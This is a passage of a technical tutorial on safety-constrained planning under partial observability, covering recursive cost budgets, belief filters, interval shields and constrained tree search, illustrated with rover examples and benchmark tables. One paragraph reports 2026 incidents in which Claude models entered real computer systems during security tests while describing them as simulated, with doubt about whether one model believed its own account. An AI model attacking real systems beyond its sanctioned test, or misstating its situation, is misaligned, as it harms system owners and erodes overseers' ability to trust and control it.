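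The contradiction violates *Bellman's principle* that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever situation the agent has reached. Many planners depend on this principle because it lets them solve later situations separately and work backwards. With a single budget at the start, the situations can't be solved separately, because whether the rover may enter A after "rocky" depends on what it would have done after "clear". If the "clear" branch cost 4 instead of 2, the average would be 6, and entering A in both cases would exceed the budget.

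### A budget checked at every later belief

Ho and colleagues' solution is the *recursively constrained POMDP*, which applies a budget at every belief the agent can reach. The remaining budget d starts at ĉ and changes after each action:

$$d_0 = \hat{c}, \qquad d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - C(b_t, a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

C(b_t, a_t) is the expected cost of the action under the current belief. Dividing by γ converts what is left into the terms of the next step, from which discounting starts afresh. For example, if the budget is 5, γ is 0.9 and the first action has an expected cost of 2, the remaining budget is 3/0.9 = 3.33. At every step, and after every possible history, the policy must satisfy

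$$V_C^\pi(b_t) \le d_t,$$

where the left side is the expected cost from now on. In the cave, approaching the tunnels costs nothing. Without discounting, the remaining budget is therefore 5 after either reading. The rover may enter A after "clear", at an expected cost of 2, but not after "rocky", at 8.

The recursive budget also simplifies planning in some ways. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets the requirement, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Under a plain budget, a policy may gain by choosing at random between an action that stays well within the budget and one that exceeds it. Under the recursive budget, each action in such a mixture has to be acceptable by itself, so the policy can always pick the one with the highest reward. Bellman's principle also holds again, as long as the planner treats the belief and the remaining budget together as the agent's situation.

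The recursive budget subtracts expected costs rather than actual ones, so it doesn't cap the cost of each run. After one "clear" reading the rover may enter A, and in 20% of those cases it hits rocks and incurs a cost of 10, twice its budget. Ho and colleagues consider this a reasonable compromise, since an agent that is never sure of the state would otherwise have to be extremely cautious. Wachi and colleagues describe almost the same recursion for visible states, but with actual costs subtracted. That version caps the total cost with certainty if the agent stays within the remaining budget at every step.

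### What the recursive budget costs in reward

Ho and colleagues compared the two kinds of budget on several small problems. In the Tiger problem, an agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger, and incurs a cost of 1 each time it listens. In RockSample, a rover on a grid decides which rocks are worth sampling. Tunnels is a larger version of the cave, with three tunnels. "Over budget" is the share of runs in which the remaining budget, calculated from expected costs, fell below zero.

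| Problem | Plain budget: reward | Over budget | Plain budget with replanning: reward | Over budget | Recursive budget: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 | 51% | 6.12 | 0% | 10.00 |
| Tiger | −1.69 | 75% | −2.98 | 14% | −5.75 |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 10.43 | 51% | 1.68 | 78% | 6.52 |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 11.98 | 41% | 9.64 | 18% | 11.77 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 10.78 | 36% | 11.17 | 20% | 6.61 |
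| Tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.22 | 31% | 1.03 |

The policies with the recursive budget never exceeded it. In the problems with positive rewards, they earned 2% to 39% less reward than the policies with the plain budget and no replanning. In Tunnels, the plain policy went through the most rewarding tunnel in 51% of runs, even when it had seen rocks there. The recursive policy never used that tunnel, which has rocks 80% of the time.

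Part of the lost reward comes from a slower algorithm. When Ho and colleagues raised the budget to 1,000, so that it no longer restricted anything, their algorithm reached a reward of 15.3 on the seven-rock problem after 1,000 seconds, while an ordinary POMDP solver reached 24.0. The planner has to treat the same belief with different remaining budgets as different situations, which slows the search. On the four-rock problem both methods reached 16.9, so the drop from 10.43 to 6.52 there more likely comes from the stricter requirement. The loss of 2 in the simplified cave is exact.

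### The case for the plain budget

Researchers had already debated this problem for agents that can see the state, after Moshe Haviv published an example in 1996 in which a constrained plan stops being optimal partway through. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) partly defend the plain budget in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. They prove that the rest of the plan remains optimal if the budget at each later state is adjusted for what the plan spends elsewhere. In the rover's case, the "clear" branch uses 0.5 × 2 = 1 of the budget. That leaves 4 for a branch with probability 0.5, so the adjusted budget after a "rocky" reading is 4/0.5 = 8, which equals the expected cost of entering A.

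This accounting makes sense if the designer cares about the average. Suppose a company runs a thousand rovers in different caves and wants to limit its total spending on wheels. In the simplified cave, always entering A earns 12 per rover and always taking B earns 10, with the same expected wheel damage. The recursive budget would sacrifice reward without reducing the expected wheel damage. But this argument depends on the rovers' luck being largely independent, which it wouldn't be if they all explored the same cave and hit the same rocks.

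This accounting is much less attractive when a branch is rare, because it can give that branch a very large budget. If a branch has a 1% probability and the others have zero cost, its adjusted budget is 5/0.01 = 500. Chong and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to limit the risk of going broke before retirement. Winning the lottery is so unlikely that going broke after a win hardly affects the average, so the optimal plan is to squander the winnings.

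Stricter requirements can fail in the opposite way, by ruling out every policy. In Haviv's example, there is a 50% chance that the system enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. No policy can then meet a 12.5% limit that must hold with certainty. Similarly, no policy would meet the recursive budget if every route had an expected cost above 5 after some unlucky reading, even if the average over all readings were low. Chong and colleagues recommend constraining only outcomes that the agent's decisions can influence.

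### Choosing a requirement

A plain budget suits costs that are tolerable individually and matter mainly in total, such as energy, delay or wear across many runs. It is also the easiest to implement. According to Wachi and colleagues, the widely used open-source tools mostly support expected budgets and total-cost caps that hold with certainty. The recursive version is more appropriate if the system will replan during a run, or if an operator would object to it responding to unfavorable observations with actions that are expected to exceed the limit.

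For a failure that ends the mission or injures someone, a chance constraint on the whole run is usually clearer than a cost budget, because nobody has to decide how many units of cost to assign to a crash. The designer should state how long a run lasts, since a 1% limit is much stricter over a year of operation than over a ten-minute flight. A per-step limit is useful mainly for dividing the run's allowed risk among its steps.

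A tail limit is better when failures vary in severity, from a light scrape to a collision at full speed, but it requires good information about rare outcomes. With α = 0.01 and 1,000 simulated runs, the estimate depends on only ten of them.

Requiring certainty is appropriate when a failure is unacceptable and the agent has some way to rule it out. Wachi and colleagues note that such requirements usually increase safety and reduce reward. They also advise deciding whether the requirement applies during training or only afterward, because many algorithms guarantee safety only after training.

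One system can combine several of these requirements. A rover might have to avoid a mapped cliff with certainty, keep the chance of getting stuck below 1% per mission, and stay under a limit on average wheel wear.

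## Estimating the hidden state and knowing when to distrust the estimate

A planner checks each of these requirements against its belief. If the belief understates the probability of rocks, a plan can meet a 1% limit according to the belief but far exceed it in the cave. The plan's safety therefore depends on how the agent computes its belief and how wrong that belief can be.

### Three ways to store a belief

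The exact method stores one probability per state and updates them all with Bayes' rule after every step. That is easy for a rover with two states, but not for a drone with three position and three velocity coordinates, because a grid with 100 values per coordinate has a trillion cells.

A *Kalman filter* stores only a mean, which is the best estimate, and a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each quantity is and how the errors are related. For the drone, that is 27 numbers. The result is exact if motion and measurements are linear and all noise is Gaussian, because the belief is then always a single bell curve. But if the measurements show that the drone is two metres to the left or right of a pillar without showing which, a single bell curve centres on the pillar, where the drone certainly isn't. Extended and unscented Kalman filters can handle some nonlinear motion, but their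 beliefs still have only one peak.

A *particle filter* stores a sample of possible states, called particles. After each action, the filter simulates a possible next state for every particle. It then weights each particle by how likely the new observation would be in that state, and draws a new sample in proportion to the weights. Particles that fit the observations well get copied, and the others tend to drop out of the sample. *Real-time Fault Detection and Situational Awareness for Rovers* (Dearden, Willeke and colleagues, 2004) used this method to diagnose faults in planetary rovers.

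| Method | What it stores | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact update | One probability per state | A manageable list of states | There are too many states |
| Kalman filter | A mean and a covariance matrix | Linear motion and measurements, Gaussian noise | The belief has several peaks |
| Particle filter | A sample of states | A model that can simulate the system and score observations | Hazards are rare, or the state has many dimensions |

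### How a particle filter loses a rare hazard

Suppose that a hazard has a probability of 0.001 and the filter draws 1,000 particles. On average one particle represents the hazard, but the chance that none does is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

In 37% of draws, the filter therefore assigns the hazard zero probability, and a planner that relies on the filter computes no risk from driving into it. In another 26% of draws, two or more particles land on the hazard, and the filter overstates its probability at least twofold. Reducing the chance that no particle lands on the hazard to 1% takes about 4,600 particles.

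Later observations may not correct a particle filter that has missed a hazard. Suppose the hazard is rocks, which don't move, and the rover's sensor reports "rocky" five times in a row. Each reading multiplies the odds of rocks by four, so an exact update would raise their probability from 0.1% to 51%. A filter without a "rocky" particle has no weight to multiply, so its estimate stays at zero.

A filter can also lose states it once represented. After many updates, a few particles may hold most of the weight. Engineers monitor this with the *effective sample size*, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one of 1,000 particles has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size is about 4. The controller by Enwerem and colleagues resamples whenever this number falls below a threshold. Resampling evens out the weights, but it can't bring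 back a state that no particle occupies. According to *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025), this loss, called particle depletion, gets worse with more dimensions and longer runs, and adding new particles that fit the latest observations can help.

*Risk Sensitive Particle Filters* (Thrun, Langford and Verma, 2001) proposed drawing particles in proportion to probability times risk, where risk measures how bad it would be to lose track of a state. If the rare hazard gets a risk of 100 and everything else a risk of 1, about 91 of the 1,000 particles represent the hazard. A planner that needs the true probabilities can divide out the risk factor.

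They tested the idea on a simulated rover whose wheel got stuck and whose gear later broke. As Dearden and colleagues also report, an ordinary filter with up to 10,000 particles never recognised either fault as the most likely state, and one with 100,000 recognised them slightly late. The risk-sensitive filter identified the faults with as few as 100 particles. The researchers had tuned the costs by hand for this test, but they also tested the filter on sensor data from a robot in an assisted living facility. After the robot lost track of its position, a simple planner crossed forbidden boundaries 57 times on average with the risk-sensitive filter and 96 times with the ordinary one. The method only protects against hazards that the designer has included in the model.

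### When sensor errors share a cause

Even an exact update goes wrong if the sensor model is wrong, as when dust on the rover's lens makes four readings worth only one. A small chance of such a fault is enough to spoil the arithmetic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all readings simply repeat the first one, and that they are otherwise independent:

| "Clear" readings in a row | Probability of rocks if readings are independent | With a 10% chance of a shared fault |
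|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 20 | Below one in a trillion | 18% |

After four "clear" readings, the risk of rocks is 4.6%, almost 12 times what the rover would calculate by assuming the readings were independent. Further "clear" readings raise the risk, because a sensor that is right 80% of the time should make some mistakes, and 20 identical readings suggest that it is stuck. If it is stuck, all 20 readings provide only as much evidence as one. To get the risk below 4.6%, the rover would need evidence that doesn't share the fault, such as a reading from a different sensor.

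Real perception systems often make errors that persist. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) notes that an unsafe region that is hard to detect now will probably be hard to detect at the next step. Software can also create a shared error from a single good reading. If a camera image feeds both a map and a terrain classifier, a third component that combines the two may count the same image twice. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026) describes this problem in estimator networks with loops. Cautious rules for combining estimates avoid the double counting but discard some useful information, so the designer has to decide where to use them.

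### When nobody knows the classifier's error rates

The rover calculation also treats the sensor's 80% accuracy as known. If the sensor is a neural network that labels camera images, the designer has to estimate its error rates from a limited number of test images. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) developed a shield for this situation in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They assume that the designer knows how the system moves and that there are finitely many states and labels.

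Scarbro and Mangal's method starts by counting the network's errors. Suppose the network labels 80 of 100 images of clear tunnels "clear", but also gives that label to 20 of 100 images of rocky tunnels. Scarbro and Mangal compute Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals, which remain valid for small samples. The 95% interval is 70.8% to 87.3% for the rate of correct "clear" labels, and 12.7% to 29.2% for the rate of false ones. By Boole's inequality, the probability that both intervals contain the true rates is at least 90%.

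These ranges replace the single observation probabilities, which turns the POMDP into an *interval POMDP*. A history now leads to a set of beliefs, because each combination of error rates within the ranges gives a different one. For the rover, the set is a range:

| "Clear" readings | Probability of rocks if accuracy is exactly 80% | Range based on 100 images per terrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12.7% to 29.2% |
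| 2 | 5.9% | 2.1% to 14.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 6.5% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.04% to 2.8% |

With more than two states, the exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to track, since the number of its corners can grow exponentially with time. Scarbro and Mangal therefore enclose it in a simpler set that records only the lowest and highest probability of each state. They find each bound with a linear program, which can't directly handle two steps in Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies two uncertain quantities, the predicted probability of a state and the label's probability in that state, so they replace the product with linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies. The rule also divides by a total, and they remove this division by rescaling the variables. The simpler set contains every possible belief but may also include impossible ones.

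The last step reuses a shield designed for visible states. For each action, the new shield calculates the probability that the old shield would allow it under each belief in the enclosure, and permits the action only if the lowest of these probabilities is at least a threshold β. Suppose the old shield allows the rover into tunnel A only if A is clear, and β is 95%. After three "clear" readings, the lowest probability that A is clear is 93.5%, so the rover has to wait. After four, it is 97.2%, and the rover may enter. A shield designed for an accuracy of exactly 80% would have let the rover in after three.

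### What the interval shield guarantees and achieves

The guarantee has two layers. With a probability of at least λ, which the designer chooses, the test images lead to intervals that contain all of the true error rates. If they do, and if each action that the old shield allows keeps the system in its safe set with a probability of at least γ, then

$$P(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H.$$

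This bound shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, it guarantees a probability of only 36% over 20 steps. Guaranteeing 99% over those 20 steps would require β to be about 0.9995.

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield in simulation, with 200 runs per setting. In TaxiNet, an aircraft must follow a runway's centreline, and the error rates come from a real vision system. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a grid of 49 cells but sees only three different labels. A run counted as "stuck" if the shield blocked every action. The comparison shield tracked a single belief, using the estimated error rates as if they were exact. Each shield used the threshold that gave it the fewest failures.

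| Test | Error rates within the intervals | Single belief: failed / stuck / finished | Set of beliefs: failed / stuck / finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Random | 35.5% / 15.5% / 49% | 25.5% / 21.5% / 53% |
| TaxiNet | Chosen to cause failures | 37.5% / 14% / 48.5% | 27% / 34.5% / 38.5% |
| Obstacle | Random | 16% / 52% / 32% | 6% / 80% / 14% |
| Obstacle | Chosen to cause failures | 12% / 56% / 32% | 8% / 78% / 14% |

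Tracking a set of beliefs reduced failures in all four cases, but fewer runs finished in three of them. A quarter of the TaxiNet runs still failed, which would be unacceptable for a real aircraft. The shield by Carr and colleagues, which uses only the belief support, did worse on these tests. It blocked almost every TaxiNet run from the start and left 98% to 99% of Obstacle runs stuck, because it treats a state with a 49% probability the same as one with a 0.01% probability.

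The extra caution isn't always worthwhile. In a pole-balancing test where the labels almost identified the state, every shield that could run, at its best setting, finished 97% to 99% of runs. The set-of-beliefs shield was too slow for that test and for another with 344 states. A faster version tracks 500 sampled beliefs instead of an enclosure, but it loses the guarantee because it may miss the worst belief.

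The guarantee also doesn't cover the dusty lens, because it assumes that the probability of each label depends only on the current state. If dust makes every reading repeat the first, a false "clear" is followed by another 100% of the time, far outside the interval of 12.7% to 29.2%. The shield would let the rover into tunnel A after four readings, when the risk of rocks was still about 20%. Fog or a new camera could also push the error rates outside their intervals. One partial remedy is to estimate reliability separately for each image. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) does this by training a model to predict, from the input, how large the perception system's errors are likely to be.

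### How much sensor error a policy can tolerate

A designer who can't reliably bound the error rates can instead ask how wrong the sensor model can be before the policy becomes unacceptable. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) compute the largest deviation δ in any observation probability for which a policy's performance stays above a chosen level.

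For the rover, δ is simple to find. Taking one reading and entering A only after "clear" has an expected cost of 1, which is proportional to the rate of false "clear" readings. With a limit of 2, that rate could rise from 20% to 40%, so δ is 0.2. For larger problems, Kraske and colleagues try a value of δ, compute the worst case, and keep halving the range that must contain the answer. This works because a larger δ can never improve the worst case.

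The analysis covers errors that stay the same throughout a run and errors that may depend on the history. History-dependent errors can do more damage but are easier to analyse. For policies with finite memory, the calculation takes polynomial time for history-dependent errors and up to exponential time for fixed ones. Implementations handled problems with tens of thousands of states. The result is most useful for policies designed with a rough sensor model, such as those in the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

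Another option is to restrict where the system relies on its estimate. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) verifies a safety filter only in regions where the robot's inference should be reliable, and uses the filter only there. Testing the whole system at once would count failures caused by bad inference against the filter, making it more restrictive than necessary.

### Ambiguous scenes

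In many scenes, an agent has to consider far more than two possibilities. If each of 10 objects could belong to any of five classes, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, combinations. Similarly, if every observation could have come from any of three similar-looking junctions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible explanations after 10 steps. *Robot Safety in Partially Observable Domains* (Indelman, 2025) explains that planning makes this worse because the agent must also consider the ambiguous observations it may receive later.

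The usual solution is to keep only some of the hypotheses. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, keep the smallest set of states whose total probability reaches a threshold θ. In their example, a kitchen robot asks a vision-language model whether two shelves are clear, and the model gives probabilities of 60% for the top shelf and 95% for the bottom one. If the answers are independent, the probability is 57% that both shelves are clear and 38% that only the bottom one is. With θ = 90%, the robot keeps only these two states. If it acted only on the most likely state, it might put the milk on the top shelf and hit a hidden object. By considering both states, it can choose the bottom shelf, which is clear in each.

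The dropped states have a total probability of 5%, so even a plan that is safe in every remaining state could fail 5% of the time. Without more information about the dropped states, a planner can't certify a 1% limit unless θ is at least 99%. Indelman describes tighter bounds that a planner can compute while running, without examining the hypotheses it has dropped. These calculations also require accurate probabilities. Azran and Keren point out that a set with a nominal probability of 90% contains the true state 90% of the time only if the perception model is well calibrated.

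### Wrong beliefs that persist

Under Bayes' rule, a state that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. *Dynamic Correction of Erroneous State Estimates via Diffusion Bayesian Exploration* (2025) gives the example of an emergency team that guesses early on where a hazardous leak is. If the guess rules out the true location, later sensor data can't correct it. A very small starting probability is much less harmful. If the rover began with a one-in-a-million probability of rocks, ten "rocky" readings in a row would raise it to about 50%. But if the rover underweighted the readings, treating each as only 1.1 times as likely in a rocky tunnel as in a clear one, it would need 145 of them to reach 50%.

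Language models acted on a wrong belief of this kind in several incidents that became public in 2026. In September, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems during security tests. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case, the model Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate instances of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. In another case, a research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica, but stopped its attack once it realised the mistake.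 Anthropic has some doubt that Mythos 5 fully believed what it said about its surroundings. In reruns, hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to say they were real but barely changed what it did, and it mostly stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

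## Searching for a plan that keeps within the safety limit

An agent with a reliable belief still has to find a policy that respects its safety limit, and it can't check every candidate. With three actions and two possible observations, there are over 14 million four-step plans. Some planners compute and store a complete policy before the agent starts. Others search while the agent is running and consider only what could follow from its current belief.

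### Solving the problem before the agent starts

*Point-based value iteration* plans only for a sample of the beliefs that the agent could reach. It works backwards from the last step, building longer plans out of shorter ones and keeping the best plan for each sampled belief. For each plan it stores the expected reward from every possible state, so it can calculate the plan's value under any belief as a weighted average. SARSOP, which solved the seven-by-seven gridworld, is a point-based solver.

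With a cost budget, the solver must also store each plan's expected cost from every state. For "enter A", the expected cost is 10 if the tunnel is rocky and 0 if it is clear. The solver can no longer keep only the most rewarding plan for each belief, because an agent with little budget left may need one with a lower expected cost. Kim and colleagues addressed this in 2011 by solving a small linear program at each sampled belief to find a good mixture of plans.

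Poupart and colleagues (2015) used linear programming for the whole problem. Their method treats any belief outside the sample as a weighted mixture of sampled ones, which leaves a constrained MDP with finitely many states. But the resulting plan can rely on information the agent won't have. If the sample contains only 0%, 50% and 100% probabilities of rocks, a belief of 20% becomes a 60% chance of being at 0% and a 40% chance of being at 50%. The solver can then plan to enter A at 0% and B at 50%, at an expected cost of zero. But the rover has to decide at 20%, where entering A has an expected cost of 2.

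*Column generation*, which Walraven and Spaan applied to these problems in 2018, needs only an ordinary POMDP solver. It assigns a penalty weight to cost, uses the solver to maximize reward minus weighted cost, and mixes the resulting policies. Suppose tunnel A earns the rover 10 and tunnel B earns 6, the rover takes one reading first, and the budget is 2 instead of 5.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
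|---|---|---|
| Always enter A | 10 | 5 |
| Enter A only after "clear" | 8 | 1 |
| Always enter B | 6 | 0 |

The method might start with "always A" and "always B". The best mixture within the safety limit enters A in 40% of runs and earns a reward of 7.6. Each unit of cost adds (10 − 6)/5 = 0.8 units of reward, so the method sets the penalty per unit of cost at 0.8. With that penalty, entering A only after "clear" scores 8 − 0.8 = 7.2, while the first two policies score 6 each. The method adds this policy and finds a new mixture, which always enters A in 25% of runs and follows the reading in the rest, earning 8.5 at a cost of 2. The penalty falls to 0.5, and the method stops because no other policy then scores higher than the two in the mixture.

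Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, note that solvers of this kind can only handle problems with a limited number of discrete states, actions and observations. The gridworld, for example, had only 49 cells.

Wang and colleagues also plan in advance, but they limit the probability of an unsafe state instead of the average cost. They use a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions. It first finds a single sequence of actions and observations that leads to the goal and keeps that probability below the limit in every belief along the way. With a 1% limit, the rover's sequence might be four "clear" readings followed by entering A. The algorithm then looks for a safe continuation for every other observation the rover might receive, such as going to B after "rocky".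 If one is missing, the algorithm rules out the failed plan and searches again, allowing more steps when it runs out of plans. The finished policy respects the limit after every possible sequence of observations, which a limit on average cost does not ensure.

### Searching while the agent runs

Monte Carlo tree search simulates possible futures, concentrating on the promising ones. In POMCP, the best-known version for hidden states, each node of the tree represents a history of actions and observations. Each simulation starts by drawing a state from the current belief, so the rover's tunnel A is initially rocky in about half of the simulations. The planner then moves down the tree, choosing an action at each node, while a simulator supplies the next state, observation and reward.

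When a simulation reaches a history that isn't in the tree yet, the planner adds a node and estimates the reward from the rest of the run, often by following a simple policy to the end. It then goes back up the path, updating the average reward of each action. As *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) explains, the simulated states that pass through a node also serve as an approximate belief, so the planner doesn't need to store an exact one. When the planning time runs out, the agent takes the best action at the top of the tree, receives a real observation and searches again from there.

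When observations are continuous, as with distance readings, two simulations almost never produce the same observation, so each would create its own branch and the tree would stay shallow. *Progressive widening* prevents this by letting the number of branches grow only slowly with the number of visits. If the limit is the square root of the number of visits, a node with 100 visits has about 10 branches, and the planner can visit each branch often enough to look further ahead.

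### Putting a price on cost

The algorithm CC-POMCP, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, introduced, combines this search with a price on cost. It needs only a simulator, not a full table of probabilities. Each node stores average costs as well as average rewards, and at history h the planner chooses the action a with the highest value of

$$Q_R(h,a) - \lambda\,Q_C(h,a) + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}}.$$

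Q_R and Q_C are the average reward and cost that follow the action, and λ is the price. N counts visits, so the last term favours actions that the planner has rarely tried, with κ setting how strongly. Between simulations, the planner compares the estimated cost at the top of the tree with the budget ĉ and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(Q_C - \ĉ)\big)$$

The step size α controls how fast the price moves. Suppose the rover has a budget of 2, the price starts at zero, α = 0.1 and the rover's estimates are exact. At a price of zero, the best policy is always to enter A, which is 3 over budget, so the price rises to 0.3. The same policy is still best at 0.3, so the price rises again to 0.6. At 0.6, entering A only after "clear" is better. That policy is 1 under budget, so the price falls to 0.5, the same price that column generation found. At that price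 the two policies are equally good, and the planner can mix them.

In practice the estimates are noisy, and the price may still be far from its final value when the agent has to act. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, studied this problem for visible states. Their search stores a curve of trade-offs between reward and cost at each node. For the rover, the curve would join the three policies in the table, and the planner could read off the best mixture for any budget without waiting for a price to settle.

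One test simulated a vehicle in Manhattan that could accept or refuse maintenance jobs, with a penalty for arriving late. CC-POMCP and Threshold UCT each ran about 350 to 390 simulations per decision. CC-POMCP kept the average cost within the limit in 94% of settings, compared with 75% for Threshold UCT. But it did so by refusing almost every job, and it earned as little as a tenth as much. Statistical tests also ruled out Threshold UCT exceeding the limit by more than 0.05 in practically every setting.

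Penalties can also enforce other requirements, such as a limit on tail risk. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) enforces such a limit and gives guarantees that hold after a finite number of simulations.

### Giving each branch its own price

CC-POMCP gives cost the same weight at every node. Stocco and colleagues use a small example to show how this can mislead the search. In a numerical version, a rover has a cost budget of 1 and can turn back, for no reward or cost, or drive on to a fork. The left branch has a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, and the right branch has a reward of 4 and a cost of 1.

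The right branch is the best single route within the safety limit, but it doesn't score highest at any penalty. The left branch scores highest when the penalty is below 5, and turning back scores highest when it is above 5. The search therefore spends its time on a route that exceeds the safety limit and one that earns no reward.

This can be acceptable under a plain budget, which limits only the average cost. A rover that tosses a coin to decide whether to turn back or go left has an average cost of 1 and earns 5 on average, more than the right branch earns. But half of its runs cost twice the budget, so the single price is an obstacle if the designer wants the rover to stay within the budget on every route.

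Recursive dual ascent, proposed by Stocco and colleagues, sets a separate penalty weight on cost for each history. Each new node inherits its parent's weight, which the method then adjusts by comparing the estimated cost from that point with the remaining budget. At the fork, the rover still has its budget of 1. The left branch's expected cost exceeds that, so the weight at the fork rises above 6 and the right branch scores higher. Driving on then has an expected cost of 1, so the weight at the start can stay low.

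The table shows their results from 100 runs each on the Tiger and light-dark problems and 10 runs on the carbon storage problem. In the light-dark problem, an agent on a line has to find its position by going near a light, where its sensor works best, before heading for its goal.

| Problem | Budget | Prices | Reward | Average cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.9 | One | −4.83 | 0.66 | 59% |
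| Tiger | 0.9 | One per history | −16.17 | 0.30 | 27% |
| Light-dark | 0.1 | One | 30.31 | 0.092 | 10% |
| Light-dark | 0.1 | One per history | 28.00 | 0.017 | 2% |
| Carbon storage | 0 | One | 3.90 | 0.001 | 80% |
| Carbon storage | 0 | One per history | 3.93 | 0.001 | 90% |

In the Tiger and light-dark problems, using a single penalty met the safety limit on average, which is enough for the plain requirement. Local penalties helped individual runs stay within the limit. They greatly reduced reward in Tiger, but in light-dark any loss was small and well within the statistical error. In light-dark they also directed the search better, with 63% of simulations starting with the best first move, up from 49%. In carbon storage, the two methods differed by a single run. When the limit is zero, one high penalty works everywhere, so local penalties add little.

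Local prices take longer to settle because each must converge separately, and neither version guarantees safety if the search stops early. After each real action, both versions update the budget by subtracting that action's average cost. Kurečka and colleagues show that this update can cause an agent to exceed a plain budget. In their example, the budget is 0.5, and an action leads with equal probability to two states. In the first, the agent can choose how much cost to accept in return for reward, while in the second it always incurs a cost of 1. An agent that keeps its budget of 0.5 in both states incurs 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second, an average of 0.75. It would have to incur no cost in the first state to meet the original budget. The same subtraction is safe with the recursive budget of Ho and colleagues, which would reject the action because it can lead to a state that costs more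 than 0.5.

### Limiting the probability of failure

To satisfy a chance constraint, a search must track the probability of failure. RAO*, which Santana, Thiébaux and Williams published in 2016, keeps an optimistic estimate of each branch's reward and a lower bound on its risk. It discards any branch whose lower bound exceeds the limit. If the rover may fail in at most 1% of runs, RAO* can immediately rule out entering A after one "clear" reading. The rover has a 50% chance of reaching that branch and a 20% chance of meeting rocks there, so entering A would add 10 percentage points to the run's risk. RAO* handles only discrete states, actions and observations.

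ConstrainedZero, the planner by Moss and colleagues, is for larger and continuous problems. A neural network takes a summary of the belief, such as its mean and standard deviation, and estimates the future reward, the most promising actions and the probability of failing later in the run. To train the network, the planner runs many simulated episodes and records at each step the belief, the search result, the reward that followed and whether the run later failed. The network learns from these records, and the planner uses the improved network to generate new ones. During use, the network's estimates replace long simulations at the edge of the search tree.

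The planner chooses among actions whose estimated failure probability is below a threshold. A fixed threshold can leave it with no actions at all, so ConstrainedZero adapts the threshold Δ(b) at each belief b:

$$\Delta(b) \leftarrow \Delta(b) + \eta\,(\text{err} - \Delta_0)$$

Δ₀ is the target, η is a small step size, and err is 1 if the latest action's estimated risk was above the threshold and 0 otherwise. With a 1% target, each risky action raises the threshold 99 times as much as an acceptable one lowers it. The planner also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest risk estimates of the actions it has tried. If the safest of these has an estimated risk of 3%, the threshold rises to at least 3%, so at least one action is always available.

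When choosing an action, the planner uses the larger of the target and the adapted threshold as its limit. Adaptation can therefore loosen the limit but never make it stricter than the target. The planner may choose an action that it estimates to be above the target, particularly if it has found nothing safer. This is sensible for an agent that must act, but it means the target isn't guaranteed to be met.

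Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three problems, with 100 simulated runs of each. The first was a light-dark problem in which stopping anywhere except near the origin counted as a failure. In the second, an aircraft had to avoid another by changing its vertical speed, with as few alerts and reversals as possible. In the third, an agent chose where to drill and how fast to inject carbon dioxide underground, and any leak counted as a failure.

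| Problem | Target | ConstrainedZero | Fixed threshold | No neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 1% | 1% | 66% | 1% |
| Aircraft avoidance | 1% | 0% | 3% | 32% |
| Carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 69% | 100% |

The looser threshold led to far fewer failures, probably because the fixed version gave every action a score of zero when none met the target, so a 2% risk scored the same as a 90% one. Without the network, the search stayed safe in the localisation problem but earned a reward of only 1.86, compared with 13.07 with it. The trained network without any search was almost as safe and earned nearly as much, so most of the benefit came from training.

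A hundred runs are too few to confirm a 1% target, because even zero failures would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 3%. ConstrainedZero's main practical advantage was that its designers could set the target directly. An otherwise similar planner that subtracted a penalty for failures had to be run with many penalty sizes, from 10 to 1,000, to find a good balance, and it still didn't match ConstrainedZero.

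### When the rule for combining risks goes wrong

ConstrainedZero combines the risk p of the next step with the later risk p′ by the rule p + (1 − p)p′. This rule assumes the two failures are independent, but a hidden state often links them. Suppose a rover has a 50% chance of having faulty brakes, which would make each of two slopes fatal. The risk of each slope is 0.5, so the rule gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The true risk is 0.5, because a rover that survives the first slope will also survive the second.

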